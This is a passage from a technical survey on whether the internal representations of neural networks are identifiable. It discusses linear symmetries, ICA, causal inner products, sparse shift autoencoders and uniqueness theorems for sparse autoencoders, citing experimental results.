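By cosine similarity, the tokens are unrelated in one version and fairly similar in the other. With $g_2 = (-1, 1)$ and $f = (2, 5)$, the scores are still 2 and 3, but the cosine is −0.71. We can get any cosine strictly between −1 and 1 this way.

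A transformer has no spare matrix at this point to apply an arbitrary $A$, but its existing weights allow some of these changes. If the last LayerNorm multiplies the first coordinate of $f$ by a learned factor, we can double that factor and halve the first entry of every output vector. The perpendicular output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) then become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), with a cosine of −0.6.

Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the changes they survive. The table gives a selection.

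| Quantity | Any invertible linear map | Rotation and uniform scaling | Rotation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of dimensions the activations span | survives | survives | survives |
| Whether one subspace lies inside another | survives | survives | survives |
| Cosine between two directions | changes | survives | survives |
| Which activations are nearest neighbours | changes | survives | survives |
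| Length of an activation | changes | changes | survives |
| Reconstruction error of an SAE | changes | changes | survives |

Steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change behaviour, also transform differently from probes. A steering vector is a change in $f$, so it is multiplied by $A$. A probe takes dot products with $f$, so its weights transform like $g$. In the example, (0, 1) remains (0, 1) as a steering vector but becomes (1, 1) as a probe. Researchers often use a probe's weights as a steering vector, but whether the two coincide depends on the choice of axes.

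### What identical outputs do fix

Behaviour still fixes much of the representation at the output layer. Roeder and colleagues proved that if two models of this form have the same number of dimensions and always give the same probabilities, and their output vectors meet a certain condition, then a single invertible matrix maps one model's final activations to the other's.

The proof is short. We pick a reference token $y_0$ and compare every other token with it. The sum in the denominator cancels, leaving

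$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big)$$

The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too. If the activations have $m$ dimensions, we choose $m$ tokens and put the differences $g(y) - g(y_0)$ into the columns of a matrix $L$. Doing the same for the other model, with activations $f'$, gives a matrix $L'$. Then

$$L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(x) = L^{-\top}L'^\top f'(x)$$

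The matrix $L^{-\top}L'^\top$ depends on the tokens but not on the text, so it's the same for every input.

The proof needs $L$ and $L'$ to be invertible. This requirement, called the diversity condition, means there must be at least $m + 1$ tokens whose differences from the reference token point in $m$ independent directions. The two-dimensional example has only two tokens, so it needs a third, and one with output vector (0, 0) is enough. The log ratios of the first two tokens to the third are 2 and 3. Solving for $f$ with the known output vectors then gives (2, 3) in one version and (2, 1) in the other. Language models have far more tokens than dimensions (GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens), and Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) regard the condition as mild in *I Predict Therefore I Am*.

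The theorem rules out nonlinear differences between the final activations of equivalent models. If a linear probe can read sentiment from one model, some linear probe can read it equally well from any equivalent model. The theorem does not establish whether the activations also match the hidden variables that produced the text.

But the theorem covers only the last layer. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes the identifiability of earlier layers as an open problem. Two networks can compute the same $f$ through quite different steps, and most interpretability research is about those steps.

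### Can we choose the right angles?

A principle about meaning might fix the angles between concepts even if behaviour doesn't. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose that two concepts should be perpendicular if they can vary independently. Language and gender can, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian can't, because the same word can't undergo both at once. Park and colleagues call an inner product, which is a rule for computing lengths and angles, causal if it makes all pairs of independent concepts perpendicular.

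To find one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its language tells us little about its gender, and likewise for other independent concepts. They arrive at

$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(g)^{-1}\,v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are differences between output vectors and $\mathrm{Cov}(g)$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. If we apply a linear map to every output vector, the covariance changes in a way that exactly cancels it. In the three-token example, measuring from the token at (0, 0), the cosine between $g_1$ and $g_2$ is now 0.5 in both versions. But other rules would also make independent concepts perpendicular. The requirement leaves one free number per dimension, and they set all of these to 1 without claiming a principle for doing so.

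They tested the rule on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For all but one concept, the word pairs that expressed it, such as "king" and "queen" for male to female, differed in roughly the same direction, much more so than random pairs. The directions for most pairs of concepts were close to perpendicular. For the prompt "Long live the", adding the male-to-female direction made "queen" more likely than "king". In similar prompts, it did not change the odds of "King" relative to "king".

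In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object that the rule makes almost everything perpendicular. The toy example has an extreme form of this problem. Any three tokens in two dimensions give a cosine of 0.5 unless they lie on a line, whatever the tokens are, because the inverse covariance turns every triangle into an equilateral one. Real vocabularies have many more tokens than dimensions, so their angles aren't forced in this way. But when Golechha and colleagues applied the same transformation to the model Gemma-2B, words for joy came out roughly perpendicular to sadness rather than opposite to it. Nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", showed the same pattern, as did untrained output vectors.

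The steering result doesn't answer this objection. At the last layer, steering changes the log odds of "King" against "king" in proportion to the causal inner product between the gender direction and the difference between those two words, so the odds stay constant exactly when the two are perpendicular. The shared direction of the word pairs is better evidence, and it doesn't depend on a special inner product, since parallel lines stay parallel under any linear map. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still treats a causal inner product near zero as a sign that two language concepts are separable, which is risky if nonsense concepts also score near zero.

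Another approach takes distances from the outputs themselves. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, count two final activations as close if they lead to similar next-token probabilities. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, extends this to earlier layers. For a small change $\delta$ to an activation,

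$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the matrix $G$ depends on the activation. In 99 measurements on 11 models, the median ratio of the actual change to the predicted one was 1.000.

These distances are the same in all equivalent networks. But they measure effects on the next token, which may be only part of what we want to know about a concept. At an earlier layer, an activation from a text about cats and one from a text about tax could lead to the same next-token probabilities, which would make the distance between them zero.

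### When outputs are only close

Separately trained models never have exactly the same output probabilities, so the theorem of Roeder and colleagues doesn't strictly apply to them. Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that two models can have nearly identical outputs, as measured by KL divergence, without having nearly equivalent activations. KL divergence is the measure that standard training reduces.

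Their construction uses a classifier that gives almost all the probability to one label for each input, so the positions of the other labels affect only tiny probabilities. They rearranged the clusters of activations, together with the matching output vectors, and then lengthened all the output vectors, which concentrates the probability further. As the length increased from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the original and the rearranged model fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the two models' activations, which is 1 if they are linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

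They found a similar rearrangement in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, and the correlation was 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so the result shows that equally good networks can differ internally, but not that networks with nearly identical outputs do. The networks also had only two-dimensional final activations, which leaves little room to arrange ten classes.

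The follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), compares two models' logits, the scores before they become probabilities, where differences between unlikely labels count fully. If the logits are close enough, the models' activations must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if no label's probability falls below some minimum $\tau$, and the bound then contains the factor $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice.

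This matters for distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. On a set of bird images, students trained to reduce KL divergence classified the birds at least as well as their teachers. But linear probes for attributes such as crest colour, which worked well on the teachers, did little better than chance on these students. The probes worked much better on students trained to match the teacher's scores. Those students also had a lower KL divergence, though, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the internal differences from the effect of imitating the teacher better.

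### But we have the actual weights

Researchers usually study one network with known weights, so for some purposes it doesn't matter that other weights would produce the same behaviour. A probe trained on a deployed model works on that model, even though it would fail on a rotated copy. Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a particular network are facts about that network. They add that an angle which changes between equivalent networks is a property of the weights and the training that produced them, not of the function the network computes. Anyone who claims that such an angle is more than a fact about one network has to show that it recurs across training runs.

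The symmetries also matter for explanations of a single network. If we can change the cosine similarity between two directions without changing any output, that similarity can't explain the output by itself, though it may do so together with the weights that read those directions. We can check a finding by applying one of these symmetries to the model and repeating the analysis. If we rotate the residual stream, an SAE trained on it should learn the same dictionary, rotated, because rotations preserve both its reconstruction error and its sparsity penalty. An SAE trained on an attention head's keys might not pass the equivalent test, since a general linear map changes which reconstruction errors are large, and training could then favour a different dictionary.

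## Can the hidden variables behind the data be recovered?

Statisticians have studied a version of this problem that starts from data instead of a network. They assume that a few unseen factors, called latent variables, produced the data, and ask when the data are enough to recover those factors. In the usual example, two people talk at once at a party, two microphones each record a mixture of both voices, and the task is to recover the separate voices from the recordings. A researcher who thinks that activations are mixtures of concepts faces much the same problem.

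### Linear mixtures

Independent component analysis, or ICA, assumes that the sources are statistically independent and that the mixing is linear:

$$x = As$$

We observe $x$ but know neither the sources $s$ nor the matrix $A$. Suppose there are two sources, and each follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

$$p(s_1, s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}$$

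Suppose the recordings are $x = As$, where the matrix $A$ mixes independent Gaussian sources $s$ with zero mean and equal variance. The joint density of the sources depends only on the distance from the origin, so it stays the same under any rotation $R$. The rotated sources $Rs$ are therefore also independent and Gaussian, and mixing them with $AR^\top$ produces the same recordings, because $x = (AR^\top)(Rs)$. So we can't determine from any amount of data whether the real pair is $(A, s)$ or $(AR^\top, Rs)$.

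Now let each source be a coin flip, worth +1 or −1, and rotate the axes by 45 degrees.

| Sources | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |

The rotated coordinates are uncorrelated, but they aren't independent, since one is zero exactly when the other isn't. We can therefore reject them, though not with principal component analysis, which uses only variances and correlations.

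Kurtosis gives a more general way to find the axes. If two independent sources have variance 1 and their kurtosis exceeds the bell curve's value of 3 by $\kappa$, which can be negative, then

$$\text{excess kurtosis of } (\cos\theta\, s_1 + \sin\theta\, s_2) = \kappa\,(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)$$

This excess equals $\kappa$ along the true axes and falls to $\kappa/2$ halfway between them, so we can find the true axes by rotating until the excess is as far from zero as possible. For Gaussian sources $\kappa$ is zero, so the excess is zero at every angle and this method can't identify the axes.

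In 1994, Pierre Comon proved the general result that we can recover the sources up to order and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian, as summarised in *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022). *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) includes a proof for non-Gaussian sources. When Gaussian noise is also present, the proof can rotate the noise to convenient axes because this doesn't change the data.

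Concepts in text should be far from Gaussian, since most concepts are absent from most texts. They are less likely to be independent. For example, texts about wine are probably in French more often than texts about baseball are.

### Nonlinear mixtures

If the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function, independence no longer identifies the sources. The basic construction goes back to Georges Darmois in 1952. Suppose we observe people's heights and weights and want two independent factors behind them. We take

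$$y_1 = F(x_1), \qquad y_2 = F(x_2 \mid x_1)$$

where $y_1$ is a person's percentile for height and $y_2$ is their percentile for weight among people of the same height. At every height, $y_2$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so it is independent of $y_1$. The two percentiles also let us work out the original height and weight. By the standards of ICA this is a perfect solution, but $y_1$ is only height on a new scale. If the real factors were genes and diet, it would mix them.

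There are many such solutions. Starting with weight gives a different one, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out. We could also start with some combination of height and weight, so any such combination could count as an independent component, as the review *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised the construction in 1999, and Francesco Locatello and colleagues used a variation of it in 2019.

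Knowing how the true sources are distributed isn't enough to recover them either. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes another of Hyvärinen and Pajunen's counterexamples, which stretches the true sources until they are Gaussian, rotates them, and reverses the stretching. The results are independent and have the original distributions, but each one mixes the true sources. This works even when the true sources aren't Gaussian, because a nonlinear function can make any continuous source Gaussian.

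A trained network may still find the true factors, but these results imply that a perfect fit with independent factors is no evidence that it has. In their 2026 position paper, Joshi and colleagues cite Locatello's work to argue that we can't use reconstruction error or sparsity to choose which of several trained models to believe.

### What restores recovery

Recording something else alongside the data, such as the time or place of each observation, can help. Suppose our two Gaussian voices both have variance 1 in the morning, but the first has variance 4 in the afternoon. Any rotation of the axes gives independent coordinates in the morning, but in the afternoon, coordinates rotated by 45 degrees have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so they aren't independent. Only the true axes give independent coordinates at both times.

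Similar results hold for nonlinear mixtures if the extra variable changes the sources in enough different ways. We can then typically recover the sources up to their order and a separate invertible function of each. For example, we might get the logarithm of the temperature instead of the temperature, but not a blend of temperature and humidity. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* restricts the mixing instead of the sources. It assumes that each source affects only some of the observations, in a pattern that a rotation would disturb.

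Causal representation learning allows the factors to cause one another instead of assuming they are independent. For example, a text's topic might influence its sentiment. The method usually needs data from several interventions on the factors. An intervention changes how one factor arises and leaves the mechanisms behind the others unchanged, but in a description that blends the factors, several mechanisms would seem to change at once. The interventions act on whatever produces the text, such as by asking a writer to change the topic, not on a network's activations.

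Pairs of observations can also be enough, if only some of the factors differ within each pair. Nobody has to know which ones.

### Sparse shift autoencoders

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. One of its text pairs describes a "pretty pink round matte frame" and an "ugly grey round metallic frame". The descriptions differ in three of their five concepts: opinion, colour and texture. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) takes the difference between the model's activations for the two descriptions and expresses it as a combination of as few concept changes as possible.

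The theory assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so the difference in activations is

$$\delta^z = A_V\,\delta^c$$

where $\delta^c$ lists the changes in the concepts that vary within pairs, and the columns of $A_V$ are their directions. These directions must be linearly independent, which means that there can't be more varying concepts than dimensions. The changes must also span all the varying concepts. Under these assumptions, perfect reconstruction recovers the concept changes up to an invertible linear map. That isn't enough for steering, because each learned direction could still change every concept at once.

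Sparsity removes the remaining freedom. Suppose the true coordinates are sentiment and topic, and a rival description uses their sum and difference.

| Change in (sentiment, topic) | Rival description | Nonzero entries, true and rival |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 2) | 1 and 2 |
| (0, 3) | (3, −3) | 1 and 2 |
| (2, 3) | (5, −1) | 2 and 2 |

A blended coordinate is zero only if none of its concepts changed, or if the changes cancel exactly. The theory assumes that the sizes of the changes vary continuously, so exact cancellation has probability zero. Blending therefore never reduces the average number of nonzero entries, and raises it whenever the pairs are diverse enough. In that case, the SSAE recovers the changes up to order and scale.

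If sentiment and topic always change together, only the last row occurs. Both descriptions then need two entries every time, so sparsity doesn't favor the true one. For two concepts, the theorem needs some pairs in which only sentiment changes and others in which only topic does. With three concepts, none has to change alone, and it is enough for some pairs to differ in sentiment and topic, some in topic and language, and some in sentiment and language. In general, among the pairs in which a given concept stays fixed, each other concept must change at least once.

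The theorem also requires the limit on nonzero entries to equal the true average number of changed concepts, which nobody knows for real text. In practice, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues limit the sum of the entries' absolute values instead, and choose the limit by checking which settings give similar results from different random starts.

They tested SSAEs on the final layer of Gemma-2-2B. To score recovery, they matched learned coordinates to labelled concepts and averaged the correlations, so a score of 1 would be perfect. The table compares SSAEs with GemmaScope, a set of ordinary SAEs trained on a large corpus, and with linear probes, which learn from the labels.

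| Dataset | SSAE | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

SSAE's large advantage is on correlated concepts, in a purpose-built dataset of word pairs. For refusal, SSAE and GemmaScope differ by less than SSAE's results vary between training runs, and the probe does much better than both. SSAE directions did transfer well. For example, an English-to-French direction learned from words for occupations also worked on words for household objects.

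Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues suggest that in practice we can pair texts at random. But two random texts differ in many ways, and the theorem does not apply if the varying concepts outnumber the dimensions. Superposition, if it occurs in large models, would make this more likely. It is also unclear what recovery is good for, because when the team gave the SSAE more coordinates than there were varying concepts, the recovery score dropped substantially but steering became more accurate.

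### Does predicting the next token recover concepts?

SSAEs need pairs, but language models learn from ordinary text. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu and colleagues ask what next-token prediction alone can recover. They assume that hidden concepts $c$, each with a limited number of possible values, produce both the text so far, $x$, and the next token, $y$:

$$p(x, y) = \sum_c p(x \mid c)\,p(y \mid c)\,p(c)$$

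The concepts can depend on one another in any way, but once we know them, the text so far must give no further information about the next token. After "Barack Ob", the concepts must therefore include whatever makes "ama" likely. The proof never uses Liu and colleagues' description of the concepts as human-interpretable, so it would work equally well for variables that no person could name.

By Bayes' rule, for every combination of concept values,

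$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(c \mid x) + \log p(y \mid c) - \log p(c \mid x, y)$$

We average both sides over $c$, weighting each combination by $p(c \mid y)$. The first term on the right becomes a weighted sum of the $\log p(c \mid x)$, with weights that don't depend on the text. The second depends only on the token. The third is an error term. Comparing each token with a reference token and solving for the final activation, as in the proof by Roeder and colleagues, then gives

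$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c \mid x)\big]_c + b$$

So the final activation is approximately a linear function of the log probabilities of the concepts given the text. This would explain why the activations for "man" and "woman" differ in a similar way to those for "king" and "queen", since both pairs differ mainly in gender.

For the error to be small, the text and next token together must almost determine the concepts, and the tokens being compared must indicate nearly the same concepts. But meeting the second requirement also seems to shrink the useful term, because its weights are differences between what the tokens indicate about the concepts. The remaining error could therefore still be large relative to that term. The theorem also assumes that the model has learned the true next-token probabilities.

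Even if the approximation is good, the activation is only a linear summary of the model's beliefs about the concepts, and in general we can't recover the full list in brackets from it. The list has an entry for every combination of concept values, so 20 yes-or-no concepts give 1,048,576 entries. A final activation has at most thousands of dimensions, so $A$ can't be inverted.

In simulations with known concepts, linear classifiers read the concepts more accurately when there were more observed variables, as the theory predicts. For real models, Liu and colleagues used the 27 word-pair concepts from Park and colleagues. They compared each concept's direction with the weights of classifiers for all 27, and a direction mostly matched its own classifier and no other. This only weakly supports the theorem, because a classifier trained to separate the two sides of some word pairs will tend to point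 along the difference between them whether or not the theorem holds. Liu and colleagues also trained four kinds of SAE on Pythia models. For each concept they picked the SAE feature that best matched the classifier's output, and the average correlations were all below 0.8.

In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), an overlapping group, make the result more usable. They argue that if the text almost determines the concepts, the activation is approximately a mixture of the log probabilities of individual concepts. Twenty yes-or-no concepts then need only 40 entries, two for each concept. Many unmixings still fit equally well, so they add a sparsity penalty. They apply it to approximate probabilities instead of log probabilities, because a log probability of zero means that a concept is certainly present. Uniqueness then depends on theorems about sparse dictionaries.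 The resulting features correlated at about 0.70 to 0.80 with supervised classifiers, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for SAEs. The advantage was not statistically significant when they used the features to train classifiers from a few examples on 113 other datasets.

*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) shows that a finite list of numbers can contain everything needed to predict the next token, but that linear regression identifies the list only up to an invertible map.

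### The data's variables and the model's variables

These theorems are about the factors that produced the data, but a model can predict the data well without computing with those factors. The SSAE theorem excludes this possibility by assuming that activations are linear in the data's concepts.

Planetary orbits make a good test because we know what produces them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on orbits simulated with Newton's laws, and it predicted new orbits accurately. They then fine-tuned it on small datasets to predict the force on a planet. A model that already relied on Newtonian mechanics should have learned this easily, but the transformer's predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed depending on the sample of solar systems.

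In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed part of the failure to dividing positions into thousands of separate tokens, which left the earlier model with a poor representation of space. They gave their own transformers continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each could attend to.

| Past positions visible | Fit of a linear probe for force (R²) | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
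|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The transformer that saw two positions represented the force almost perfectly, as Newton's account would require. The one that saw 100 represented the ellipse, as in Kepler's account, and predicted more accurately. The same law generated the data for both, and the difference came from the length of the context. In this setup, a planet's position and velocity determine both the force and the ellipse, so the orbits don't favor either description. However, these are probe results and don't establish which quantity either network used to make its predictions.

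*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes non-identifiability from this kind of mismatch between what a researcher measures and what they claim. Proving that the data's hidden factors are identifiable doesn't remove the mismatch.

Sometimes the two sets of variables do match. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes into a single stream of 432 possible tokens, with nothing to mark which process had contributed what. To predict well, a transformer has to track how likely each hidden state is. This takes 242 dimensions for all combinations of states, but only 10 if each process is tracked separately. The activations settled into about 10 dimensions, with a separate subspace for each process, perpendicular to the others, even in a model with room for all 242. When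 the processes weren't quite independent, the transformers still began with separate subspaces, although this made their predictions worse. They added dimensions later.

These transformers represent beliefs about the hidden states rather than the states themselves, which fits the log probabilities in the theorem of Liu and colleagues. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the work to processes that influence each other and adds causal evidence: overwriting the belief about one process at a time steered the model's predictions. Researchers had designed the processes in these experiments, so they knew in advance which beliefs to look for.

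## When is there only one sparse way to decompose activations?

An ordinary SAE has no labels or paired texts to learn from, so only sparsity can favour one set of axes over another. Suppose a corpus contains 45 English sentences about cats, 45 French sentences about tax and 10 French sentences about cats. The table shows how many nonzero numbers it takes to represent each sentence in the earlier two-dimensional network.

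| Axes | Cats only (45) | French only (45) | Both (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and French | 1 each | 1 each | 2 each | 110 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 2 each | 2 each | 1 each | 190 |
| Rotated by 20 degrees | 2 each | 2 each | 2 each | 200 |

Rotating the axes moves the single-feature sentences off them, so each of those sentences needs a second number.

### More directions than dimensions

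Superposition makes this harder. Suppose the same network also has a direction for cookery, (0.71, 0.71). The activation (2, 2) could then come from a French sentence about cats, with two features at strength 2, or from a sentence about cookery alone, with one feature at strength 2.83. No activation would be ambiguous if every sentence had at most one feature.

The general condition depends on the spark of a dictionary, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions. Here the spark is 3. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that a code with at most $k$ nonzero entries is unique if the spark is greater than $2k$. If two different codes of this kind gave the same activation, their difference would combine at most $2k$ directions to give zero, which a spark above $2k$ rules out. In $d$ dimensions the spark is at most $d + 1$, so for GPT-2 Small,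 which has 768 dimensions, the condition can't hold with more than 384 features active at once.

This shows when a known dictionary gives unique codes, but identifying the dictionary too requires inputs that combine its directions in enough ways. For dictionaries with no more directions than dimensions, *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) proves that many data points are enough if they are well spread over the subspaces spanned by all but one of the directions. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) shows that uniqueness is typical even when the data are noisy. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) applies similar reasoning to trained classifiers. If the labels depend on sparse hidden variables through a matrix that meets the spark condition, the network's representation meets it too, so the variables can still be recovered in principle.

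The classical theorems compare dictionaries that have the same number of directions and the same limit on how many can be active at once. Nobody knows either number for a language model.

### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues allow both numbers to vary. They postulate that some dictionary reproduces the activation for every text $x$ exactly:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

The matrix $A$ has $M$ columns of length one, and the code $z(x)$ has at most $K$ positive entries and no negative ones. They also assume that, for some fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

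$$\lVert Av \rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert_2$$

for every $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. This is half of what is known as the restricted isometry property. It prevents small sets of directions from cancelling or nearly cancelling, so the activation determines the code.

The last assumption, richness, requires texts varied enough that, for every set of $K$ features, the combinations of strengths that occur don't all fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. The cat and French features meet this requirement if their strengths vary freely, but not if each strength is always 0 or 2, because the four possible points then lie on three lines through the origin.

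Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 concerns any rival dictionary that also reproduces every activation and satisfies the same kind of inequality. The rival must be the atomic dictionary, apart from the order of its features, if any of the following holds:

- it has $M$ directions and allows $K$ to be active
- it allows fewer than $K$ to be active
- it has fewer than $M$ directions and allows fewer than $2K$ to be active.

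The atomic dictionary meets only the first condition, so no rival can meet either of the other two. Nobody can describe the activations with fewer than $K$ active features, and any dictionary smaller than the atomic one needs at least $2K$ active features for some texts.

The blue square example from Leask and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because the example isn't rich. Each colour or shape is either present or absent, and no object has two colours. A dictionary of the nine colour-shape combinations therefore needs only one active entry per object, while a dictionary of the three colours and three shapes needs two. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" varied independently, a single "blue square" direction could reproduce only one ratio between them.

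The proof uses the fact that finitely many smaller subspaces can't cover a larger one. By richness, the span of any $K$ atomic directions must therefore lie inside the span of a single group of rival directions. If both dictionaries have the same size and sparsity, these spans are equal. When two groups of atomic directions share exactly one direction, their spans intersect in the line along that direction. The spans of the corresponding rival groups must intersect in the same line, so the rival dictionary contains that direction too.

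To rule out smaller rivals, Peng and colleagues link each atomic direction to the rival directions needed to build it. By Hall's marriage theorem, we can pair every atomic direction with a different rival direction exactly when each set of atomic directions has links to at least as many rival directions as it has members. Sets of up to $2K$ meet this condition because independent directions can't be built from a smaller number of others. If the rival allows fewer than $2K$ active features, any $K$ atomic directions also have links to fewer than $2K$ rival directions in total. Peng and colleagues prove that these two facts together make every larger set meet the condition too, so the rival has at least $M$ directions.

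Richness is a demanding assumption that no finite collection of texts strictly satisfies when $K$ is 2 or more. It requires every combination of $K$ features to occur. With 131,072 features and 128 active at once, as in the largest SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained, there would be about $10^{439}$ combinations. The theorem also assumes the postulate that activations have an exact sparse decomposition of this kind. It shows that such a decomposition is unique, but gives no evidence that one exists.

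### What a dictionary that is too small recovers

Real SAEs probably have fewer directions than a language model has features, and they reproduce activations only approximately. The recovery principle, Theorem 2, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of texts in which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these fractions for all features except the $m$ most common. A dictionary of size $m$ approximately recovers feature $i$ if

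$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. The dictionary's error must be within a constant factor of the best possible, and it must allow $K$ active features. Each feature must also sometimes occur without each other feature.

Combining features that often occur together doesn't necessarily make a dictionary smaller. Suppose someone usually sees a tree beside a pavement and uses a single word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word meaning "without the pavement", so they would be better off with one word for "tree" and another for "pavement".

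The guarantee is weak. If the frequencies fall off as $1/i^2$, it covers a number of features proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, so making the dictionary 100 times larger increases that number only 10 times. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the guarantee covers.

Hierarchies need a separate theorem, because a feature for dogs may never be active without one for pets. The directions are then no longer unique. For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

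$$z_{\text{pet}}\,a_{\text{pet}} + z_{\text{dog}}\,a_{\text{dog}} = (z_{\text{pet}} + \lambda z_{\text{dog}})\,a_{\text{pet}} + z_{\text{dog}}\,(a_{\text{dog}} - \lambda a_{\text{pet}})$$

Both sides use two features, and each feature is active on the same texts as before. Theorem 3 therefore guarantees only that a large enough dictionary recovers which texts activate the parent and child features. This may not matter for detecting dogs, but steering with the dog direction will have different effects for different values of $\lambda$.

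### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions on about 90 million texts. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest entries of each code instead of penalising their sum. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, and called a direction persistent if it had a match in every larger SAE.

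| SAE size | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% |

These SAEs allowed 32 or 64 active features, while the largest allowed 128. Retraining the 4,096-direction SAEs with 128 active features lowered persistence to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

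They also trained SAEs on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions had a match across two collections, compared with at most 15%, and usually close to zero, for principal component analysis (PCA). To test hierarchies, they looked for single features that detected known categories, such as a word's first letter, a city's continent or a species' family. On average, SAEs of the two largest sizes were best at detecting both broad and narrow categories.

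The comparison across text collections is more informative than the one across sizes, which PCA would pass because its first 512 components are the same however many more we keep. But PCA is a fairly easy baseline to beat, and clustering might also find similar groups in different collections even if there were no atomic features. The matching threshold of 0.7 is also loose. The matches aren't accidental, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions almost never have a cosine that high. But an equal mixture of two perpendicular features, like the 45-degree axes in the cat and French example, has a cosine of 0.71 with each feature and would count as a match for either one.

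### Features that occur together

If two features are always active together in fixed proportions, we can replace them with one combined direction, and no amount of data will separate them. Frequent but imperfect co-occurrence is harder to assess. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proved a uniqueness theorem without fixing the number of features in advance. It assumes that:

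- each input has a small, bounded number of active features
- features have substantial strength when they are active
- different features have nearly perpendicular directions
- for any two of the $n$ features, the share of one feature's inputs that also contain the other is far below $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The features are then approximately unique up to order, scale and splitting, where splitting means that another dictionary may divide one feature into several.

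In simulations with 256 features, the recovery rate fell sharply as co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 6%. For 131,072 features the threshold would be under 0.3%, and real concepts are unlikely to stay below it. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of broad and narrow features in their largest Gemini SAE. In each pair, such as "cheese" and "cheddar", the broad feature was active at least 70% of the time when the narrow one was. This theorem does not apply to features like these, but the theorem about hierarchies might.

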